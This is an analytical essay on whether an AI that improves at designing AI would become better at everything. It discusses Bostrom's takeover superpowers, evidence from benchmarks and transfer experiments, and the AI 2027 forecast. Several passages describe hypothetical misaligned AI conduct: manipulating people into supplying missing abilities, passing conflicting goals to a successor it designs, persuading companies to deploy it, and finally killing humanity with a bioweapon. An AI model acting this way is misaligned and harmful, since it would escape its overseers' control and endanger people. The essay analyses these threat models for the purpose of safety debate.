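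Another reader called the single quantity a red herring, since an AI could improve several abilities at once. A small model supports this. Let x be skill at programming and y be skill at choosing experiments, and suppose that each improves at a speed equal to the level of the other:

dx/dt = y

dy/dt = x

If both start at 1, both grow exponentially, although neither equation contains a quantity called intelligence. Now add skill at negotiating, z, which contributes nothing to AI design but improves when designers work on it:

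dz/dt = c × x

The constant c measures how readily design ability turns into negotiating skill. If z also starts at 1, it reaches 1 + 99c by the time x and y have grown a hundredfold. Negotiating skill then rises about fiftyfold if c is 0.5, not quite doubles if c is 0.01, and doesn't change if c is 0.

Exponential growth therefore needs only abilities that improve one another, not a single quantity as Fodor claims. But we can't work out c from the growth of x and y, however fast they grow, so Fodor's doubt about the abilities outside the loop remains.

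The same reader suggested that a few features of the mind might account for nearly all reasoning ability, and gave the example of the writer Tim Ferriss, who used general learning techniques to pick up languages, investing and publishing. Fodor answered that both human intelligence and the history of AI seem to show that intelligence depends on many separate functions, each suited to particular tasks, and that Bostrom needs to give evidence for anything simpler. Language models have since weakened the part of this answer that rests on the history of AI.

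### How broad does an AI designer have to be?

AI research involves much more than programming. Researchers read papers and decide which results to believe, plan experiments, divide a limited supply of chips among them, and persuade colleagues that an idea is worth trying. A system that did all of this better than people would already have a fairly wide range of skills.

Bostrom makes a similar point about engineering. He suspects that an AI might need a wide range of abilities to invent extraordinary technology, including understanding what its users want, predicting how a design will behave outside the laboratory, dealing with unexpected faults and obtaining materials, though he can imagine one that has no other talents. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had poor judgement, which is evidence for his view. Whatever eventually improves such agents' judgement about experiments may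 also improve it in other fields.

This argument covers only the skills that AI research uses, which rarely include comforting a dying patient or deceiving an enemy general. For the skills that research does use, the argument supports only the claim that the AI would be competent, which is much weaker than the claim that it would surpass people. An AI could become the world's best designer of AI because it writes and tests code a thousand times as fast as people do, even if its explanations are only clear enough for colleagues to follow.

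An AI that designs other AIs may not need to be competent at everything, because others can supply what it lacks. If people in the company negotiate for chips, deal with regulators and decide what customers want, the AI can take over the rest of the research without learning to do those things. An AI working without people would need broader skills, so the argument that designing AI requires broad competence gets stronger as people do less of the work.

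Bostrom expects the abilities most closely related to improving AI to be "nerdy" ones, such as mathematics, programming and engineering. An early self-improving AI might therefore resemble a brilliant person with no social skills. *Superintelligence 8* lists as an open research question whether an agent could become good at predicting economies but not astronomical events, or whether agents that modify themselves under competition would converge on the same general abilities.

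### Building the missing skill

Bostrom's main answer is that a lopsided AI need not stay lopsided. He distinguishes between a system's *direct reach*, the tasks it can do now, and its *indirect reach*, the tasks it could do after building whatever it needs. *Superintelligence 5*, another of the reading group's guides, explains that different kinds of superintelligence are good at different tasks but have the same indirect reach, because each could lead to the others.

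He applies this to six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world:

- intelligence amplification, or making AI systems (including itself) more intelligent
- strategizing
- social manipulation
- hacking
- technology research
- economic productivity

A system has one of these powers only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation in that area. Bostrom claims that a system with the power of intelligence amplification could use it to acquire the other five. This is Chalmers's claim about H′, applied to the abilities that matter most for gaining power.

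An AI might not need to start with skill at designing AI to gain other skills. A comment under *Superintelligence 8* suggests that a superhuman persuader could get human AI researchers to help it, and that a superhuman hacker or entrepreneur could raise the money to pay them. But those researchers would still work at human speed, so the AI would gain its other abilities more slowly than Bostrom expects of an AI that does its own design work.

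A question in the same discussion exposes a gap in Bostrom's claim. If you had a superhuman ability to design other abilities, but each took about a year to build, which would you build first? Building five missing powers one after another would take five years. Bostrom measures a superpower against the rest of civilisation, including everybody else's AI, so a power that would have been overwhelming in the first year might be ordinary by the fifth. An AI that could build each power in a day would hardly have this problem.

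Cegłowski doubts that anyone can improve a mind in this way at all. A surgeon can't repeatedly operate on the part of their own brain that is good at neurosurgery until they become the greatest surgeon who ever lived. Brains are too interconnected for that, and artificial networks seem to be too. He sees no sign of the feature a rapid takeoff requires, which is something in an AI that designers can improve again and again to make the AI better at improving itself.

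This comparison is persuasive partly because the surgeon has only one brain. An AI can change a copy of itself, test the copy, and delete it if it is worse. It doesn't need to know where any skill is located, because training can improve a network without anyone knowing what each part does. The programs in the *Hyperagents* experiments improved themselves by testing changed copies, though they didn't change the network itself.

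Chalmers gave a similar answer to the engineer Igor Aleksander, who had argued that nobody could design a superhuman mind without complete self-knowledge and a complete theory of psychology. Chalmers said that artificial evolution, machine learning and copying the physical processes of a brain could all produce intelligence without that understanding. The theory might come afterwards, once researchers had a working mind to experiment on.

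If every part of a network influences every other part, as Cegłowski describes, training it to be a better designer will also change how it negotiates. The training might improve its negotiating, as believers in a shared ability would expect, or might damage it. The designer can avoid the damage by training a separate network to negotiate, but then that network has the skill, and the designer still has to know how to use it.

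Cegłowski also questions whether great intelligence brings power over less intelligent minds. He argues that the physicist Stephen Hawking could not have persuaded an unwilling cat to get into a carrier, even after a lifetime of studying cats. But people, unlike cats, have left an enormous written record of what persuades them, so an AI has a better chance of learning to persuade people than Hawking had of learning to persuade a cat.

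### Telling better from worse

Cegłowski mocks the intelligence explosion with a story about a robot that tells jokes. At first it is barely funny, but its designers keep improving it until it is good enough to help them. One weekend, while they are at home, it redesigns itself repeatedly. By Monday it is tens of thousands of times funnier than any human, and the designers die laughing when it tells them a joke.

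The story has a more specific flaw than its author mentions. The robot had no audience all weekend, so it couldn't find out whether its new jokes were funnier than its old ones. It could easily have spent the two days getting worse.

The same difficulty faces any designer who tries to build a missing skill. To make a system better at something, you need to be able to tell better from worse. Suppose that each new version of a system is equally likely to be one point better or one point worse than the current one, and that the designer keeps it only if a judge prefers it. If the judge is right with probability p, the average gain per attempt is:

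½ × p − ½ × (1 − p) = p − ½

On average, after 100 attempts, a perfect judge raises the system's score by 50 points, and a judge who is right 60 per cent of the time raises it by 10. A judge who decides by tossing a coin produces no gain. A judge who is right only 40 per cent of the time, perhaps because confident answers are more appealing than accurate ones, lowers the score by 10.

A designer with better ideas can make progress even with a poor judge, since more of the new versions will be improvements. But learning which ideas are good also takes feedback. Skill at AI design includes knowing how to train a network on a given score, but not necessarily knowing what a good peace treaty looks like.

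One of Hanson's readers took this objection further and argued that an AI can't evaluate any intelligence greater than its own, so it couldn't tell whether its improved version was brilliant or mad. The reader compared it to political leaders who can't judge their advisers' reasoning and so pick the ones who tell them what they want to hear. This is too pessimistic, because judging is often much easier than doing. For example, anyone who knows the rules of chess can see which of two grandmasters has won.

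Mathematics is the best case for an AI designer. The proof checker Lean rejects an invalid proof, however clever its author. A system can attempt the same theorem thousands of times and learn from the attempts that pass, without anyone having to understand the proofs. But the checker can't determine which theorems are worth proving, so even in mathematics part of the skill is hard to score.

Long-term strategy is close to the opposite extreme. A company's plan to enter a new market may take five years to succeed or fail, and luck plays a large part. Suppose one strategist's plans succeed 50 per cent of the time and another's 55 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, you would need the results of about 1,600 plans from each. A computer can check 1,600 short proofs quickly, but there have not been 1,600 comparable wars. Conditions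 also change while the results come in, so a plan that would have worked ten years ago may no longer work.

Most of Bostrom's superpowers have some parts that are quick to score and others that are slow:

| Power | Quick to score | Slow to score |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | whether a small model predicts text better | whether a new line of research pays off |
| Hacking | whether an attack gets into a test system | whether an intrusion stays hidden for a year |
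| Technology research | whether a design works in an accurate simulation | whether a drug is safe after decades of use |
| Economic productivity | whether a program passes its tests | whether a new company survives |
| Social manipulation | whether a listener agrees by the end of a conversation | whether an ally stays loyal under pressure |
| Strategizing | whether a plan wins a war game | whether a plan wins a war |

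Slow feedback therefore does not protect people from every dangerous ability. An AI could practise hacking almost as efficiently as mathematics, and short-term persuasion on anyone willing to talk to it. The objection applies most strongly to strategizing and to the parts of the other powers that take years to show results. A system trained only on the parts with quick feedback may excel at war games but still plan badly for a real war.

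### Ways around slow feedback

Cegłowski expects slow feedback to limit how fast an AI gains any ability. He argues that intelligent creatures begin life helpless and take time to learn by dealing with the world and with one another, and that more intelligent animals have longer childhoods. An AI that learned from real events would have to wait for them to happen, and the first one would have only people to talk to, so it would develop at a human pace.

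Simulation is one way to save time. When critics argued that intelligence depends on a body and a culture, Chalmers replied that engineers could put an AI in a robot body among other intelligent systems, or simulate its physical and cultural surroundings along with its brain. This would take more computing power but would not otherwise change his argument. But he was thinking in centuries, and allowed an extra hundred years for bodies and environments in what he called a "seat-of-the-pants" estimate, so his reply does not show that simulation could keep up with an explosion lasting a few years.

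How well a simulation works depends on how well we know the rules of what it simulates. A computer can reproduce the rules of Go perfectly, but nobody has comparable rules for how voters behave. An AI that practises on simulated voters learns what persuades simulated voters, and the harder it searches for a winning campaign, the more likely it is to find one that works only because the simulation is wrong. Language models are better stand-ins for people than earlier programs were because they have learned from human writing. A designer could use them to discard most of the bad plans and then test the remaining plans on real people, which would reduce the time spent waiting for real-world results but not eliminate it.

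Existing records can also save time, because the outcome of a ten-year plan begun in 2010 is already known. A designer can train a model on documents written before 2010, ask it to predict what happened next, and score thousands of its predictions in an afternoon. This could produce an excellent forecaster. It is less useful for training a strategist, because history records what happened after the plans people chose, not what would have happened after the ones they rejected. A model can learn from the best human strategists this way, but to go far beyond them it needs evidence about strategies that nobody has tried.

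Designers can also pay experts to judge answers. Doctors can compare two diagnoses, and diplomats can compare two draft treaties, without waiting for the consequences. This works as long as the experts can recognise the better answer. When they can't, they may prefer whichever answer is more persuasive.

The most promising reply for defenders of the step is that a better designer will invent methods that learn from fewer examples. The designer could develop such a method on tasks that a computer scores in seconds, then apply it to tasks whose results take years. Skill at AI design would then help with every other ability, including strategy. People show that such learning is possible, since generals can become good at strategy without fighting hundreds of wars.

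Generals learn from battles by studying why they were won or lost, not just by counting victories. SDPO, a training method that learns from error messages, is based on a similar idea. Whether a method that learns quickly from error messages would also learn quickly from diplomacy depends partly on how good the available explanations are. A computer's error message usually points to a real fault, whereas historians still disagree about why the First World War began.

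## Do the abilities of real AI systems rise together?

The abilities of AI systems have mostly risen together so far. When a company releases a new model, it usually publishes a table of higher scores in mathematics, programming, science and much else. Google's table for Gemini 3 showed the model ahead on nineteen benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

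The inductive step requires that getting better at designing AI causes a system to get better at other things, which is a stronger claim than that these abilities rise together. Two abilities can rise together for years without either helping the other, just as a child's feet and vocabulary grow over the same years.

### One factor behind many scores

Psychologists commonly study correlated test scores with factor analysis, which Charles Spearman introduced in 1904. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies it to language models by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a question. The method divides the variation in scores on each benchmark into a part shared with other benchmarks and a part specific to that one.

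Suppose a single hidden factor affects every score. A benchmark's *loading* is the correlation between its scores and that factor. If a mathematics benchmark has a loading of 0.9 and a programming benchmark has a loading of 0.8, the factor accounts for 81 per cent of the variation in mathematics scores (0.9²) and 64 per cent of the variation in programming scores (0.8²). The two sets of scores should then correlate at 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). Factor analysis estimates the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations in the data. If one factor can't reproduce them well, researchers add another.

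A single factor usually explains the differences between AI models' benchmark scores quite well. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, so the factor explained more than half of the variation on each.

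Many benchmark collections consist mostly of mathematics and programming, but *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models on creative tasks in six domains. One factor accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variation, and the figure was almost the same without the story-writing tasks. A model that is more creative in one domain therefore tends to be more creative in the others.

These correlations are better evidence of a general ability than a long list of skills would be. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. A model could have a thousand skills and still lack general intelligence in this sense if being good at some of them didn't predict being good at the rest.

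A single factor doesn't explain all the variation in benchmark scores. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a single general factor, but also some links between particular benchmarks that this factor did not explain. For example, among models with the same level of general ability, those that scored higher on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, tended to score lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. One possible reason is that popular misconceptions often sound like common sense.

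Researchers disagree on the number of factors. Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling), while Ilić found only one in the same year. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that are too narrow. Factor analysis can't reveal an ability that nobody has tested. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of human intelligence, and AI may need a different set.

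### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt to put AI models on a single scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. A simple average would not work, because few models have been tested on every benchmark. Old benchmarks also no longer separate new models once they all get nearly full marks, and old models would score almost nothing on new benchmarks.

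Schools have a similar problem when they want to compare students who took different exams. The index borrows their solution, item response theory, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. Each model gets a capability, C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, on the same scale. In the standard form of the theory, the predicted score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the formula predicts a score of 50 per cent. If a is 0.1 and the model's capability is 14 points above the difficulty, the predicted score is 80 per cent. On a benchmark with the same a that is 10 points harder, the same model's predicted score is 60 per cent.

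A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses this method to trace progress over periods longer than the useful life of any one benchmark.

The index is an interval scale, so scores can be compared by difference but not by ratio. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, according to Epoch.

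One number per model predicts most benchmark scores well. To see what that number misses, Epoch used principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variation. This sum explained about half of the variation. It gave similar positive weights to tests as different as graduate-level science questions, programming exercises and games.

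Half is well below the 75 and 81.5 per cent in the other two studies. The share in each study depends heavily on which models and tests researchers include, and Epoch also had to estimate many missing scores.

The next component was much smaller, and its statistical significance was borderline. It gave positive weight to tests of agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch named it "Claudiness". The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

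The index leaves this difference out by design, so two models can have the same ECI even if one is better at running software and the other at mathematics. The benchmarks' correlations with the index also range from 0.46 to 0.96, even though each benchmark contributes to it.

The index also covers only abilities that have benchmarks. Of the twelve benchmarks with the most weight in Epoch's general component, none tests whether a model can negotiate a treaty or keep an ally's trust. A single scale of difficulty also suits AI models better than it suits people, because some tasks that almost anyone can do are hard for models that solve advanced mathematics problems. A model with a very high ECI may therefore still be no better than people at some tasks they find easy.

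### Two explanations for the same scores

Epoch describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would rise together. In the "deep" world, performance on tasks that look unrelated depends on a single underlying ability, so developers can only raise that one ability, which improves performance on all the tasks. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities that each take separate work to improve, but developers do all of that work at once because customers want models that can do many things.

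The inductive step is much safer in the deep world than in the contingent world, where an AI that is better at designing AI is not better at anything else until somebody does the extra work of improving its other abilities.

Correlations between benchmarks can't easily distinguish these worlds. Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and pairs from different categories had similar medians of 0.68 and 0.79, although Epoch's account is inconsistent about which is which. These correlations are weaker evidence for a general ability than they look, because Epoch warns that the figure depends on how far apart the models' release dates are. For example, METR's time-horizon test covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. The newer model would beat the older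 one on almost any test, because it had far more computing power and six more years of research behind it.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that developers raise each of ten skills by 14 points a year, and that no skill affects another. Each model's score on each skill also varies randomly around the trend, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If we test models released at a steady rate over three years, the correlation between any two skills will be about 0.85, and the first principal component will capture 87 per cent of the variation. If we test only the models from one six-month period, the correlation drops to 0.14 and the component captures 23 per cent.

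So we might see a single factor explain 80 per cent of the variation even if there were no general ability. Comparing only models of the same age and size would help, much like comparing children in one school year instead of everyone from toddlers to adults.

Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agents and programming and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch considers this evidence weak and gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries. Developers would have less reason to buy this data if improvement in one field spread freely to the others. But they might buy it even if improvement does spread, because targeted practice could still be quicker.

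A better test would be whether scores on an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for rose along with scores on other benchmarks. This is hard to do because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on. Researchers also tend to publicise benchmarks on which the best models do badly, which would make abilities look less closely linked than they are.

In the contingent world, AI could still become better than people at nearly everything. Developers would need enough data and compute for each skill, and Epoch sees no limit in principle to how many skills they could cover. But developers would have to pay for every improvement, so broad progress would last only as long as they kept paying.

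This makes it risky to project past correlations into an intelligence explosion. Customers have given developers a reason to work on many skills at once. If AI systems took over the design work and concentrated on building better AI researchers, that reason might disappear. Scores that had risen together for a decade could then stop rising together, even if AI design advanced faster than ever.

### Training one skill and testing another

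Experiments can separate the two explanations. Researchers train an existing model further on one subject and test it on others before and after. If the model improves at a subject it did not practise, improvement in one skill has caused improvement in another.

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a computer checks the answers, and training makes successful lines of reasoning more likely. Mathematics and programming are the usual subjects because their answers are easy to check. They are also reasonable stand-ins for AI design, which uses a lot of both.

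*Breaking Barriers* (2025) compared existing models and ran its own training experiments. Models improved substantially in the subjects they were trained on. Some of the improvement carried over between mathematics and programming, which both have strict rules, but the paper found little evidence that it carried over to less structured fields.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) trained models on mathematics alone. The models steadily got better at mathematics they had not seen, from school word problems to competition questions, but improved only marginally at short programming tasks and at science and engineering questions. Larger models got worse at zebra puzzles, in which a solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house. These puzzles seem close to mathematics, and we might have expected larger models to generalise better, so the loss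 suggests that practice at one kind of reasoning may not improve all kinds.

A newer result is a little more encouraging. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) trained two small models, of about three and four billion parameters, on mathematics using several forms of reinforcement learning. Every form kept or slightly improved the models' scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and Big Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. The paper concludes that patterns of reasoning learned in mathematics transfer effectively. These results are better evidence that the training did no harm than that it made the models more able in general. They also don't rule out the loss on zebra puzzles, because that loss appeared in larger models and an overall score can hide a decline on one task.

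How far a skill transfers also depends on the training method. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested whether models trained on mathematics also got better at other things. Some made large gains in mathematics but failed to improve elsewhere. Models trained by reinforcement learning transferred their skill much better than those trained by supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. Supervised fine-tuning often caused models to lose abilities unrelated to mathematics, such as holding a conversation or following instructions.

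How much one skill helps another therefore depends on how the system learned the first. Defenders of the inductive step can reasonably reply to the poor results that designing AI includes choosing a training method whose benefits spread to other abilities, and that a better designer might choose a better method. But someone would still have to test those other abilities to find out which method that is.

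Some subjects also benefit more than others from training on different subjects. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) trained models on six subjects. The models got better at mathematics, programming and science when they trained on other subjects, but they improved little at logic puzzles, simulation and working with tables unless they practised them directly. Even in mathematics and programming, scores improved readily only on the easier tests.

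The paper attributes this to the extensive knowledge of mathematics, programming and science that models gain in pretraining, which reinforcement learning on almost any task helps to draw out. If that is right, much of the apparent transfer comes from knowledge the model already had. Transfer would then fail in fields that people have written little about, and would do little to help a machine go beyond what people know.

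In the same experiments, models trained on a mixture of all six subjects improved broadly, and the subjects hardly interfered with one another. A developer can therefore get a broad model by including every subject in training, which is how the contingent world would work.

These studies suggest that transfer exists but is usually modest, and depends on how similar the subjects are. Most of them used models far weaker than today's best. Their tests also consisted mostly of questions whose answers a computer can check, so they provide little evidence on whether practice at mathematics improves persuasion. Nobody in these studies trained a model on AI research itself. The closest experiment is the one with hyperagents, where skill at designing agents carried over to a new task but the language model inside the agents did not change.

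### Uneven ability in late 2026

The best models of late 2026 are often far ahead of experts in one field but behind ordinary professionals in another, which should not happen if one ability governed everything. By one count, OpenAI's model resolved 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. But when Epoch tested six models on its own everyday work in November, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

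AI abilities are also uneven within AI research. Agents such as the one Kirgis and colleagues tested handle the engineering well but judge ideas badly, so they fall short at part of the work that the inductive step assumes AI can do.

Users also notice smaller gaps between a model's abilities. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Theo Browne's complaint that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could manage a team of other agents on a long task quite well, but would then stop with a question about some internal detail that no user could understand. When asked to make a new level for the video game *Outer Wilds*, it worked for two hours and then reported that it could not continue without being told which of two obscurely named files a reviewer in the project used for its video clips.

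Such gaps show that present systems are not better than people at everything, but the weaker abilities may still be rising. The share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help doubled between March and October. A new model that is worse than its predecessor at something important would be a more direct challenge to "better in every way."

GPT-6.2 Astra may be an example. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judges it to be as intelligent as a leading model but less useful than before in many ways, and he still uses Claude Opus 5.5 for most work. This is one user's opinion, and a company might fix such faults in its next release. Still, the case fits the experiments in which training improved one skill and damaged another.

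### Should one number measure intelligence?

Whether abilities rise together became a practical question in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits on AI development based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Laboratories would agree not to pass a given level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss, has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as in the preceding years.

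Pachocki's argument assumes something close to the deep world. OpenAI maintains that developers train a model to predict an enormous amount of text, then use reinforcement learning and other methods to bring out abilities it already has, rather than building each ability separately. As prediction improved, successive models gained new abilities. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples, and GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Pachocki expects another set of major abilities when prediction loss falls to about 0.7, but does not know what they will be.

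According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ. The comparison is imperfect because an IQ score helps predict how well a person will do at particular tasks, whereas Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, that nobody had foreseen which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. A fall in perplexity may be a good sign that some abilities will improve without helping much to predict which ones.

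Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes OpenAI's data, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, and calls loss an excellent research tool. But Kaplan objects to using it as the basis for a limit, mainly because it takes no account of what models learn from reinforcement learning afterwards. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with general capability measured by Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

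| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text clearly better than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher. o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o but predicts text almost no better. A limit based only on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

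Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's advantage to reinforcement learning. Extra training of this kind raised a broad index by 22 points, but we can't tell whether that gain shows transfer between skills, because the index includes many tests of mathematics and programming, the skills that reasoning models practised most. Developers also train models on many subjects. Anthropic has several thousand reinforcement learning environments, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A rise in the index could come from a few skills that helped all the others or from thousands of skills that each improved through practice.

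Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would behave under a limit. Companies could, at almost no cost, change their training so that the loss looked worse without weakening the model. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unwanted behaviour. Kaplan would rather track several things together, including overall ability after all training, ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

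Others doubt that perplexity scores are comparable at all. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised this objection about scores from different laboratories. It also reports that Google DeepMind researchers pointed out that a low perplexity does not prove a model is accurate. Mowshowitz adds that the score depends partly on how a developer divides text into tokens.

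The two sides are closer than the argument suggests. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning and proposes using it alongside other measurements, while Kaplan would keep it as one measure among several. They differ mainly on whether the abilities that matter come from learning to predict text or can also come from what follows. Kaplan's figures show that a model's general score can rise a long way without better prediction, so prediction cannot be the single ability of the deep world. The figures don't show whether the general score itself reflects one ability or many.

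OpenAI calculates its published losses on its own code, and warns that loss on code would be a poor guide to the general capabilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models were trained on. A model's loss on code can therefore indicate its other abilities only if its training covered both. A future model trained mainly to do AI research could predict code very well, and its loss on code would not show that it had fallen behind at everything else.

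## How much of the step does the case for catastrophe need?

An AI that was better than people only at AI research, or only at AI research and hacking, could still be dangerous. The inductive step has a much stronger conclusion, that AI would become better at everything. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* points out that an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task would, by definition, be a better physicist than Einstein and a better strategist than Sun Tzu. But an AI could take control of a country without being any good at physics.

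*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that people can lose control of AI that does not surpass them in every domain, if they deploy it widely enough or connect it to important enough decisions. The paper distinguishes several ways a catastrophe could begin: a misaligned AI acts on its own, people misuse AI, an organisation fails to keep it safe, or competition pushes everyone to deploy it too early.

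The AI needs fewer abilities when people do more for it. Someone who already has a laboratory and wants to kill may lack only the design of a pathogen, and a single narrow system could provide that. An AI working against people would have to find every missing ability itself or trick someone into supplying it.

### Hacking is close to AI research, and strategy is not

If AI rapidly became far better at designing AI, it would probably also become good at hacking, even if nobody aimed for that, because both depend on understanding code and a computer can check many of the results. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, one of the scenario's co-authors expects AI hacking to frighten people before AI-assisted bioterrorism does, partly because AI has improved so quickly at coding.

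Designing biological weapons is further removed from designing AI. A system can't work out how a virus behaves in the human body just from being good at training neural networks, no matter how good it is. It could train a specialist model on published biology, but going much beyond what biologists know would take experiments. So the explosion would make it easier to build an AI that designs such weapons, but somebody would still have to decide to build it and find the data. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic's prospectus names both cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons as possible misuses of AI.

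A good designer could train a system to be persuasive in a single conversation. An explosion in design ability is least likely to bring long-term strategy or the ability to keep an ally's trust for years, because feedback on these is so slow. But an AI needs less strategy if nobody opposes it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a gradual route in which people hand over important decisions, lose the ability to make them, and finally have no realistic way to take them back. Many separate systems could bring this about without any of them having a plan. They would need to be good at a wide range of work, but only good enough for people to prefer them to human staff.

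Extinction is harder to bring about than a lesser disaster. As the paper points out, anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why people everywhere would fail to intervene, adapt or survive. A system that could prevent all three against determined opposition would need most of Bostrom's six superpowers, though still not every human skill.

### AI 2027: from coding to everything in nine months

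The most explicit recent account of the whole step is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It forecasts that AI will automate coding first, then AI research, then everything else. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long each stage would take.

A *superhuman coder* does all the coding in AI research as well as the best human engineer, but faster and in many copies. A *superhuman AI researcher* does the same for all of AI research, including choosing experiments. A *superintelligent AI researcher* is vastly better than the best human researcher, with a lead twice as large as the one the best researcher at an AI company has over a typical colleague. Superintelligence requires a similar lead over the best humans at every cognitive task.

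| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Years of human work to the next milestone | Speed of software progress (people alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 19 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 | 250 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | – | 2,000 |

The third column gives the time people would need without help from AI or extra computing power for training. To turn it into calendar time, Kokotajlo and Lifland divide by the speed-up, which rises during each stage. For example, 19 years of human work would take nine months at 25 times human speed and four weeks at 250 times. Because the speed rises from 25 to 250 times during the stage, the work takes a little under four months.

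The last row covers the move from research skill to all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure it in *jumps*, where one jump is the distance from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. They think a bit less than one jump is needed because superintelligence is measured against a whole field rather than one company. They think being vastly better at all cognitive tasks, not just AI research, takes "about half" a jump more, because many of an extremely good AI researcher's skills will transfer to other domains, especially if developers train it in environments designed to teach general skills.

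This is a very small allowance for everything outside AI research, and they give no measurements to support it. The condition about training environments also means that some of the breadth comes from deliberate training rather than from skill at research. In the transfer experiments on language models, practice at one subject usually brought only modest gains in distant ones. Half a jump seems reasonable for engineering or experimental science, which require much of the same judgement as AI research, but it is little more than a guess for persuasion or military strategy.

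The allowance for breadth also has a large effect on the forecast. With the total rounded up to 1.5 jumps, Kokotajlo and Lifland's formula and central estimates give about seven weeks for the last stage. If breadth took five jumps instead of half of one, and the speed-ups stayed the same, the last stage would take about seven years. Kokotajlo and Lifland are open about the uncertainty, giving an 80 per cent interval of 2.4 years to a million years for the human work in this stage.

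Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett object that AI research takes such a wide range of abilities that AI might automate it only after most other work. In that case, AI would have broad abilities before the explosion, as in Good's original argument. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that AI research needs broad abilities, but expect companies to automate it early because they have strong incentives and plenty of data.

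### Which of these abilities does the AI use?

Lifland retells the story in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety. In the ending where companies keep racing, the AI develops goals that conflict with people's. By late 2027, it does all the research on its successor, so it can pass its goals on. Companies and governments then deploy it widely because it is so useful, perhaps with "a bit of persuasion" from the AI. Robots build more robots in 2028, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon.

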